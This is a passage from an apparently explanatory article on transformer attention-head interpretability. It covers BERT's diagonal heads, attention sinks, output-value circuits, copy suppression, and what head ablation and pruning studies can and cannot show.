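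The formula also treats each weight as if it could change alone, but the weights in a row must sum to 1. If a head's weight on [SEP] rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the total weight on the other tokens falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so their contributions shrink to a quarter on average. [SEP] itself adds little to the head's output, but its weight determines how much the head passes on from the other tokens.

Pascual and colleagues found that heads attending to [SEP] collect context from across the input. This is compatible with the account above, because they divided each token's contribution by the total for that head, which shows where the content came from but not how much of it there was. The vector at [SEP] can contain information from the whole input, gathered in earlier layers, while the head adds very little of it.

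### What this means for a diagonal

For ordinary words, the correlation of −0.06 means that large weights don't systematically go with short vectors, so a diagonal is less misleading about the size of contributions than a [SEP] column. In heads that divide their attention between a neighbour and [SEP], like the invented one above, the output is probably more local than the map suggests.

That conclusion may not hold for an individual previous-token head, because the figure pools almost two billion token pairs from all 144 heads, and most of those pairs aren't neighbours.

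An even diagonal can also hide large differences between words. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by how often they occur in BERT's training text and averaged over all heads. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while attention weights had almost no such relationship (0.06). Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for lengths and 0.28 for weights.

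Suppose a previous-token head always gives 0.7 of its weight to the word before. In "the economy grew", its map has two equally bright cells, one from "economy" to "the" and one from "grew" to "economy". If the head follows the average trend of writing less when the attended word is more common, it writes less at "economy" than at "grew", because "the" is far more common than "economy". What a head writes can therefore depend on the words, through its value and output matrices, even when its map looks purely positional.

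### Attention sinks in current models

The attention sinks of recent models, usually the first token, produce the same kind of bright column. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) tracks one across the layers of Llama-2-7B. Attention to the first token is low at first and jumps around layer 2, exactly where the vector at that token becomes much longer. This long vector is the head's input, before the value and output matrices act on it. But the vector that the head adds from a sink is usually short, as with BERT's [SEP].

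Some sinks form later. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examines 11 model families and finds weaker sinks that appear mostly in the middle layers and last for varying numbers of layers.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that a sink absorbs spare attention and also offsets some of what the other tokens add to a head's output. A head gives many tokens small weights that it can't reduce to zero, and because those tokens' vectors point in partly similar directions, their small contributions add up. In Llama-3.1-8B, the other tokens' transformed vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another, while the first token's vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with theirs, so the sink cancels part of the sum. When the researchers shrank the sink's value vector towards zero, the model's predictions grew steadily worse, which shouldn't happen if the sink only absorbed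 spare attention.

They also point out that a head may write least when the sink has less than all of its weight. In their simplified formula, $\alpha$ is the weight on the sink, $s$ the length of the sink's vector, $\kappa$ the average length of the other tokens' vectors, and $\gamma$ the average dot product of the sink's vector with theirs:

$$\lVert o \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

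With $s = 1$, $\kappa = 2$ and a cosine of −0.2, the output is shortest when the sink has 76% of the weight, with a length of 0.81 compared with 1 when the sink has all the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute this dip to the opposition between the vectors. But the formula also gives a dip when the sink's vector is at right angles to the others, with the minimum at 80% of the weight. The measured cosines and the shrinking experiment are therefore better evidence of opposition than the dip is.

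In other models, a sink can carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied image transformers, which attend in all directions, as BERT does. In DINOv2-Giant, they found two groups of sinks with similar columns in the attention map. In the early and middle layers, the sinks' value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length, so the heads wrote almost nothing. Deeper in the model, the second group had value vectors of normal length, and the heads added nearly the same vector to every patch of the image, which Fesser and colleagues call "broadcast".

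They confirmed the difference by setting the value vectors to zero, which hardly affected the final representations for the first group but did affect them for the second. They also tested gating, which lets a head reduce its own output directly. Gated models no longer had detectable do-nothing sinks, as expected if heads had been using those sinks to limit their output, but they had more broadcast sinks.

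BERT's short [SEP] vectors resemble the do-nothing group. However, Kobayashi and colleagues saw the cancellation clearly in most heads but not all, so some heads could still use [SEP] to broadcast. The vectors' lengths also don't show whether [SEP] opposes other tokens, as the first token does in Llama. Diffusion language models are closer to BERT than Llama is, because they fill in masked words using text on both sides. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that sinks in these models move or vanish as the model generates text, and that masking the strongest ones does little harm. In decoders, however, removing sinks can severely reduce performance.

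### One map, several possible outputs

Even the right length and direction don't tell us what information a head moves. Elhage and colleagues separate this question from where the head attends by writing a head as

$$h(x) = A\,x\,W_V W_O$$

where $x$ holds the vectors of all positions, one per row. The attention map $A$ mixes rows, and the product $W_V W_O$ changes each row separately. The query and key matrices appear only inside $A$ and form the head's query-key circuit. The value and output matrices form its output-value circuit.

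Running a model twice can show that the two parts are separate. The first run records all the attention maps, and the second holds them fixed. In a model with only attention layers and no normalization, the second run doesn't use the query and key matrices, and its output is a linear function of the input tokens.

Suppose three heads all give the previous token a weight of 0.9, and the vector at that token is (3, 1), where the first number stands for which word it is and the second for whether it is plural. To keep the example short, we ignore the other 0.1 of the weight.

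| What the value and output matrices do | What the head adds | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the vector | (2.7, 0.9) | 2.85 |
| Reverse its sign | (−2.7, −0.9) | 2.85 |
| Keep only the second number | (0, 0.9) | 0.90 |

All three heads have the same diagonal map. A map of vector lengths would distinguish the third head but still show the first two as identical, although one adds exactly what the other subtracts.

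The best-documented use of a previous-token head comes from the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed. A previous-token head in the first layer helps an "induction head" in the second continue repeated text by copying, such as predicting "Berg" after "Anna Berg arrived. Anna".

1. At "Berg", the previous-token head adds information about "Anna", the word before.
2. At the second "Anna", the induction head looks for a position marked as coming after "Anna". It finds "Berg".
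3. The induction head copies "Berg", which makes "Berg" more likely as the next word.

The previous-token head's output matters here because it changes the keys in the next layer, which changes where another head attends. The previous-token head's own map would be the same even if no later head used that output.

In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied only some features of nearby words, a mixture of gender, number and tense. These features help a model choose the right pronoun or verb form. Such a head is local and has a grammatical function, but that function depends on what the head copies and may not affect where it attends.

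**Removing information.** The same researchers found hints of heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. They suggest these heads clear out information that earlier layers no longer need to keep. The map of such a head would have a bright line on the main diagonal, so a reader could easily mistake the head for one that preserves the token.

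The clearest case of suppression comes from a head whose map isn't diagonal. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a late head in GPT-2 Small, a decoder with 12 layers of 12 heads. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model may predict "love" again because it has just occurred. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

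McDougall and colleagues showed this by calculating, from the head's parameters, how attending to a single word would change every word's score. For 85% of the vocabulary, the attended word was among the ten whose scores fell the most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time. This head's attention map shows a link from "and" to "love", but a head that copied "love" would show the same link.

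All of these cases come from decoders, so they don't establish what BERT's diagonal heads write. But they show that trained models use the freedom the equations allow in what a head writes. A BERT head's map doesn't rule out any of these uses.

### Inferring a head's function from its parameters

McDougall's calculation for one head can be extended to every head in a model. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiply a head's output-value circuit by the model's word vectors on one side and by the matrix that scores possible next words on the other:

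$$M = E\,W_V W_O\,U$$

Here $E$ has one row per word in the vocabulary, and $U$ turns a vector into one score per word. We can compute $M$ without any input text. Its entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head would raise the score of "Paris" if it attended to "France".

Elhelo and Geva listed word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital or adjective to comparative. They counted a head as implementing a relation if, for at least 15% of the pairs, the second word is among the few that the head raises most. If the second word is instead among the few that the head lowers most, they counted the head as implementing the suppressing version.

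They applied this to six language models. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for most relations correlated at 0.71 to 0.95 with what the heads wrote when processing a short prompt about the first word. Removing the heads identified as mapping countries to capitals in Pythia 12B lowered accuracy on capitals from 97% to zero, while removing randomly chosen heads left it at 95%. The estimates therefore describe something the models use.

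Many heads had more than one function. Elhelo and Geva grouped the relations into four categories: knowledge, language, translation, and simple operations such as copying or finding a word's first letter. Among heads with at least one identified relation, 11% (in Llama-3.1 70B) to 38% (in GPT-2 XL) had relations from several categories, and 20% to 36% suppressed at least one relation. A label like "copying head" can thus be correct but incomplete. The 20 relations cover only a small part of language, so heads may well have other functions that this test can't detect.

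The method is less suited to diagonal heads. It can only express functions as pairs of words, and Elhelo and Geva say it is likely to miss positional features. It also finds fewer functions in early layers, where many of BERT's strongly local heads are. Heads in these layers may prepare information for later layers without favouring any particular output word. For example, a previous-token head that records "the word before was Anna" for later use might have no recognisable pattern in $M$.

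### Comparing what heads read and write

Another approach is to look at which heads could pass information to each other, without naming their functions. In GPT-2 Small, each head writes to a 64-dimensional part of a 768-dimensional space, and its queries, keys and values each read from only 64 dimensions. If a later head's keys don't read the directions an earlier head writes to, the earlier head can't directly influence, through those keys, where the later head attends.

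Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure the overlap between two such subspaces from the angles between them:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The score is 64 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It is 10 if they share exactly ten dimensions and are otherwise at right angles. Two random subspaces of this size would score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

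Yamagiwa and colleagues first tried the measure on a two-layer model with known previous-token and induction heads. They compared what the two strongest previous-token heads write with what the keys of the two strongest induction heads read. The measure was high when either previous-token head was paired with the top induction head, and low for the other pairs. An older measure from Elhage and colleagues, which gives more influence to directions with large weights, was high for only one of these two pairs and was noisier elsewhere.

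In GPT-2 Small, the new measure again linked previous-token heads to induction heads. One previous-token head also overlapped strongly with many other later heads, so its output may have several uses.

The measure could show whether two BERT heads with matching diagonals write to the same subspace, and which later heads could read from it. But reversing the sign of a matrix doesn't change the subspace it spans, so a head that copies and one that suppresses could still look identical.

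### Previous-token attention spread over several heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied several heads that attend similarly in one layer of a small four-layer decoder. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. A single piece can span several heads.

The strongest previous-token head in this layer gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also gave it substantial weight. Much of this attention came from a piece of the query matrix paired with a piece of the key matrix, both active on nearly every token. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly.

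Bushnaq and colleagues then compared what these heads read and write. The directions the heads read from overlapped about as much as random directions would, or slightly less, and the directions they wrote to overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. The researchers call this weak evidence that the heads carry mostly different information about the previous token. This may be because a single head can read only a small part of the vector at each position, so several heads together can pass on more of it.

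The main previous-token head also attended to punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries in the text, by combining the same query piece with a different key piece. Most heads in the layer did this, at distances that varied from head to head. The researchers suggest that this could help the model close brackets or keep track of quotations.

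## What happens when heads with diagonal maps are altered or removed?

Researchers can check whether a trained model relies on its diagonal heads by changing those heads and measuring whether the model gets worse at its task. They have done this in three ways, which test different things.

| Change to the head | What the head then adds at each position | Head that always attends to the previous token | Head that attends from an object to its verb |
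|---|---|---|---|
| Set all weights to zero | Nothing | Loses the previous word | Loses the verb |
| Make all weights equal, at $1/L$ for $L$ tokens | The same blend of the whole input everywhere | Dilutes the previous word in the blend | Dilutes the verb in the blend |
| Fix the weights to the head's average over many inputs | A blend that depends on position but not on which words attend to which | Hardly changes | Mostly loses the verb |

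Zeroing a head tests whether the model depends on it, while fixing its attention weights to an average tests only whether the model depends on those weights varying with the text. A purely positional head has nearly the same map on every input, so fixing its weights to the average barely changes the map.

### Disabling single heads

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by giving them uniform attention weights, in order to remove a head's learned pattern while still letting information flow through it. On every GLUE task, their fine-tuned copies of BERT-base scored higher when certain heads were disabled. The gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1% on STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, to 1.2% on MRPC, the paraphrase task. Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2%, while disabling a layer lowered the QNLI and MNLI scores by up to 0.2%. Disabling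 either of the two FrameNet heads did not lower the score.

The gains are less impressive than they look, because with 144 heads to choose from, disabling some will raise the score by luck, and the validation sets are small. The 1.2% gain on MRPC is about five of 408 validation pairs, and the 3.2% gain on RTE is about nine of 277. Luck doesn't explain all of the gain on these two tasks, because disabling a random head also helped on average. Both tasks have less training data than the other five, so fine-tuning may have overfitted.

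Some individual heads did matter. The copies fine-tuned on STS-B and RTE both relied on the same two heads, in layers 2 and 4, which gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences of a pair. This pattern compares the sentences word by word and does not depend on which words are next to each other.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set heads to zero instead and reached a similar result. They tested an English-to-French translation model by its BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the model's encoder, only eight changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed alone, and removing four of those eight improved it. In BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, they could reduce any one layer to its single best head without a significant loss of accuracy.

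### Removing every diagonal head

Guan and colleagues sorted the heads in BERT-large into four clusters and removed whole clusters at once. The diagonal heads are the cluster that favours nearby tokens. The team then tested the model, without retraining it, on SQuAD, where it has to mark the answer to a question in a passage. The unaltered model got 82.85% right.

| Type of head | Number of heads | Accuracy with weights at zero | Accuracy with uniform weights |
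|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 79.92% | 74.68% |
| Diagonal | 102 | 4.59% | 1.27% |
| Dense and vertical | 131 | 73.33% | 9.13% |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42% | 53.17% |

Removing the diagonal heads left the model almost unable to do the task. The number of heads removed can't fully explain this, because removing 100 dense heads lowered the score by only three points. With the dense and vertical heads both removed, 151 in all, the model still scored 75.31%.

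The comparison lacks a control that removes a random set of 102 heads spread over the same layers. Depth alone could make a difference, because diagonal heads occur in almost every layer, whereas dense heads are mainly in the first layers and vertical heads mainly in the last. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) presents evidence that heads in the higher layers of large language models are typically less important, because the vectors of different tokens become similar there and the attention weights become nearly even. This might partly explain why BERT's vertical heads were so easy to remove, but it doesn't explain why the dense heads in the first layers were almost as dispensable.

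Uniform weights did more damage than zeros for all four types, with the largest differences in the two types that attend strongly to special tokens. A plausible reason is that a head attending mostly to [SEP] usually adds little, so removing it changes little, whereas with uniform weights it adds an average of the entire passage at every position. Making a head's weights uniform therefore does more than switch it off, which makes it more striking that Kovaleva and colleagues saw so little effect when they did this to single heads.

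Guan and colleagues also removed attention within sentences and between sentences separately. When diagonal heads could no longer attend within a sentence, accuracy fell to 16.96% in the paper's table, or 19.96% in its text. When they could no longer attend to other sentences, accuracy stayed at 82.29%. When only the diagonal heads could attend within a sentence, the model still reached 71.80%. The dense and vertical heads played a similar role across sentences, with accuracy at 75.54% when only they could attend to other sentences.

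This is the best evidence that BERT-large depends on the local attention of its diagonal heads, at least for this task. But "within a sentence" covers a much wider range than a diagonal line, so a head that finds a verb's object eight words away would also lose that link in this experiment. Testing whether the adjacent tokens matter would require removing only the weights beside the main diagonal.

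### Why one head is dispensable and a hundred are not

The GLUE and SQuAD results come from very different operations, so they don't necessarily conflict. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled one head or one layer at a time, while Guan and colleagues removed 102 heads from across the model. If ten heads pass on information about the previous word, removing any one of them leaves nine, but removing all ten leaves later layers without that information unless they can get it some other way. Disabling a whole layer doesn't create the same shortage, because the layers above and below have diagonal heads too.

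*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) trains a small artificial model on a task with a known number of hidden features, then removes the heads one at a time, starting with the least useful. The number of heads that can be removed without a significant loss is roughly the total number of heads minus the number of features. With 16 heads and six features, for example, about ten heads would be removable. The model still needs about one head for each feature, so heads can have distinct functions even when many of them are removable.

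Michel and colleagues saw the same combination of redundancy and dependence in BERT. They ranked heads by how strongly the model's error responds to switching each one off:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the output of head $h$ on input $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. The absolute value keeps inputs on which the head helps from cancelling inputs on which it hurts. They could remove up to 40% of BERT's heads, starting from the bottom of this ranking, with no noticeable loss, but accuracy dropped sharply after that. Guan and colleagues removed only 27% of the heads in BERT-large and the model failed. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that the choice of heads matters a great deal, as well as the number removed.

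The tasks also differ in how much precision they require. For GLUE, BERT mostly has to choose between two or three labels, and approximate information about the words is often enough. For SQuAD, it has to find where the answer starts and ends among a hundred or more tokens, which requires a precise vector at every position. Nobody has run both tests on the same model. Removing all the diagonal heads from BERT-base and scoring it on GLUE would show how much of the contrast comes from the task.

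### Which heads remain after pruning

Pruning studies remove as many heads as possible and then examine what is left. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) did this with translation models that have 48 self-attention heads in the encoder. They called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time. On average, the heads that met this strict definition gave more than 0.8 of their attention weight to a single token.

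They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Nearly all the gates ended up either fully open or fully closed. They kept the decoder frozen so it couldn't take over the work of the encoder heads whose gates closed. With ten of the 48 encoder heads left, an English-to-Russian model was within 0.15 BLEU of the original. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, a model with four heads left stayed within 0.25 BLEU.

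Positional heads were among the last to go, along with heads that followed grammatical relations. A separate method that traces each prediction back through the network also ranked them among the most important. (Kadem and Zheng, in their review of head interventions, describe these positional heads as among the least important, which is the reverse of what Voita and colleagues found.)

However, as pruning removed more heads, some of the remaining positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. They could change because the model continued training during pruning, whereas researchers who simply switch heads off don't train it further. A pruned model can therefore show which functions a translation encoder needs, but its remaining heads may no longer do what they did in the original.

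The results for BERT give less support for the importance of diagonal heads. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, pruned heads and feed-forward networks from BERT-base for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its score on a GLUE task. They repeated this with five random starting points for the output layer. The runs agreed poorly on which heads survived, with agreement of 0.15 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the choice between them was close to arbitrary.

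Prasanna and colleagues then sorted the maps of the heads that survived all five runs into Kovaleva's five classes. Many of these heads were diagonal, a type they considered redundant. But block and vertical patterns were the ones clearly more common among the survivors than among all 144 heads. Having a heterogeneous map was almost uncorrelated with surviving (0.015). So in BERT, the pattern of a head's map doesn't seem to predict well whether the head will survive pruning on GLUE.

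Pruning also showed that heads and feed-forward networks can partly compensate for each other. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, the model kept 90% of its score with 22% of its heads. When they also pruned feed-forward networks, it needed 49% of its heads to keep the same score.

### Replacing attention with its average

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, fixed each head's map to its average over a set of texts:

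$$C^h = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} A^h_i$$

Here $A^h_i$ is the map of head $h$ on text $i$, and $D$ is the set of texts. The head still combines vectors from other positions, so each word's representation still includes context, but the attention weights are the same for every sentence. To keep the average from spreading the final [SEP]'s attention over many positions, the researchers always put that token last in the input, after any padding.

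They tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. They left each model frozen and trained only a small classifier on its vectors. When they fixed every head to its average map, scores fell by a mean of 8% over six tasks. They also had the classifier learn how to mix the ordinary and average maps for each head, and used the result to rank the heads by how much they depended on the input. Fixing the half that depended least made little or no difference to scores, and sometimes improved them.

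The 8% is hard to interpret on its own, because some of these tasks are fairly easy without any attention. For RoBERTa-base, Hassid and colleagues also set all heads to zero, which gives a baseline. The last column of the table below shows the share of attention's benefit that the average maps preserve. This is the gain of the average maps over no heads, divided by the gain of ordinary attention over no heads. The shares are rough because the scores have only two decimals.

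| Task | Ordinary attention | Average maps | Same diagonal in every head | No heads | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |
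| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |

The paper also gives 20% as the largest drop, which can't apply to each task separately, since the CoLA score fell by a third.

Average attention maps, which ignore the text, work nearly as well as ordinary attention for labelling individual words. That makes sense, because the best clues to whether "Green" is a name or a colour are often right beside it. But on MNLI, which requires comparing two sentences, the average maps keep only a quarter of the benefit of ordinary attention, presumably because the words to compare appear in different places from pair to pair.

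In RoBERTa-base, about 90% of the average maps had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. This is far higher than the share of local heads found in any count of BERT's heads. Some of the difference must come from averaging, which favours positional patterns. About 40% of the maps also put most of their weight on special tokens, so the scores can't be attributed to the diagonals alone.

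Giving every head the same diagonal, with weights that shrink evenly on both sides of the current token, worked much worse than the average maps. It recovered over half of the benefit for finding names but almost nothing on the four sentence-level tasks. This fits the earlier point that a layer can't treat the previous and next words differently if all its heads share one symmetrical map. The model therefore seems to depend on the particular offsets of its diagonal heads, not just on a general weighting toward nearby words.

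For a single head, the average is most useful in combination with zeroing:

| Fixing the head to its average | Setting the head to zero | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | Large loss | The model needs the head, but not its response to the text |
| Large loss | Large loss | The model needs the head's attention to depend on the text |
| No loss | No loss | The head is unimportant for the task, or other heads can replace it |

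Only the first result would be good evidence that an important head works by position alone. Hassid and colleagues found that half the heads can be given fixed maps, but they compared the two operations for all heads together, so we can't tell how many of those heads are positional and how many are unimportant.

They also found that the models with the best original scores lost the most from the replacement. With only six models, the trend is tentative, but it is a reason not to assume that the newest encoders depend as little on input-dependent attention as BERT does. The replacement also hurt masked-word prediction, the task the models had trained on, more than the other tasks.

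### Training a model with fixed diagonals

Another approach is to build fixed local patterns into a new model rather than alter a trained one. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed the attention patterns of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer. One head attended only to the current token, one only to the previous token and one only to the next. The other four covered the more distant context on each side and the start and end of the sentence.

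With 2.9 million training sentences, the English-to-German model with fixed patterns scored 24.6 BLEU, compared with 25.0 when all heads could learn. With little training data, the fixed patterns did better, raising the Vietnamese-to-English score from 26.2 to 29.2. A model with one learned head and no fixed heads scored only 25.0 on Vietnamese to English, so the fixed patterns were useful.

These patterns are fixed, so we know exactly where each head attends. Raganato and colleagues switched off one pattern at a time in all encoder layers of the trained model. The table shows the resulting change in English-to-German BLEU.

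| Head switched off | One decoder layer | Six decoder layers |
|---|---|---|
| Current word | −0.15 | +0.12 |
| Previous word | −5.72 | −3.05 |
| Next word | −1.80 | −2.08 |
| Earlier context | −4.73 | −1.42 |
| Learned head | −2.22 | −0.58 |

The previous-word head mattered most, more than the only head whose attention could depend on the text. A head can therefore be very important even if its attention depends only on position. The value and output matrices of the positional heads were still trained, so the experiment doesn't show what the model does with the previous word.

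*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) went further and replaced all learned self-attention in the encoder and decoder with fixed weights. Each head's weights followed a bell curve centred on the current token or one of its neighbours, with 0.40 at the centre and 0.24 on either side. From English to Romanian, this model scored 32.9 BLEU, compared with 33.0 for learned attention and 27.0 with no self-attention. Mixing in neighbouring words thus raised the score by about six points, and learning where to attend added only another 0.1.

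With fixed attention, accuracy on a test of subject-verb agreement fell from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap widened as the subject and verb moved further apart. On the largest dataset, English to French, the fixed model scored 1.2 points lower. These models still used learned attention from the decoder to the source sentence. When You and colleagues fixed that as well, scores fell by about 5 to 10 points on most datasets.

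These models could adapt to their fixed patterns, and You and colleagues found signs that they did. Removing the feed-forward networks lowered the fixed model's score by 3.2 points but the ordinary model's by only 1.8, so these networks apparently contributed more in the fixed model. As with ConvBERT's convolutions, success with a built-in local operation therefore doesn't show what the diagonal heads in an existing model were doing.

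### What an ablation can't establish

Removing a head gives the layers above it vectors unlike any they received in training. Some of the damage may come from that unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the head's contribution. Guan's uniform heads are a likely example. A common remedy, which Kadem and Zheng call mean ablation, replaces a head's output with its average output over a dataset. This keeps the size of the output more typical, although the output can still be unusual for a particular sentence.

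Switching off a head in a trained model can make the head look more necessary than it is. In Raganato's models, switching off the learned head lowered translation scores by 0.58 points from English to German and 0.78 in the other direction. But when the researchers trained a model with an eighth fixed pattern in its place, the scores were within 0.05 points of those with the learned head. So the task didn't require the learned head, even though the trained model relied on it. The collapse of BERT-large without its diagonal heads is ambiguous in the same way, because nobody retrained the model to see how much it could recover.

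Compensation causes the opposite error, because a small drop in performance can hide a large contribution. In the table above, removing the previous-word head did much less damage with six decoder layers than with one, probably because a deeper decoder can partly compensate. Kadem and Zheng describe backup heads that become active only when researchers remove another head. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites recent work with learned gates in which the same head can help or interfere depending on the context, so an average score may hide both effects.

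Even a large, genuine effect from removing diagonal heads doesn't show what those heads do. SQuAD accuracy could fall sharply because BERT can no longer join word pieces, recognise short phrases or tell who did what to whom, or because later heads use the output of diagonal heads to decide where to attend, as induction heads do. All of these would produce the same 4.59%. Wen and colleagues also proved that pruning a sufficiently large random transformer can produce an approximation of any given transformer, so a component can look meaningful in a pruned model without having had that function before pruning.

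Recent studies deal with this by measuring more than the overall score. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes a language model to the parts it needs to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". It then examines where the surviving heads attend and how they change the likelihood of each name. Some heads attend to "Anna" and make it more likely, while others attend to "Ben" and make it less likely.

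Other researchers check whether an intervention affects only the behaviour it is expected to affect. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2025 study in which removing heads associated with countries hurt answers about geography but not those in other categories. An equivalent test for a diagonal head in BERT would be to remove it and check, with pairs like "the dog ran" and "the hungry dog ran", whether the damage affects how BERT relates "the" to its noun or to the word next to it.
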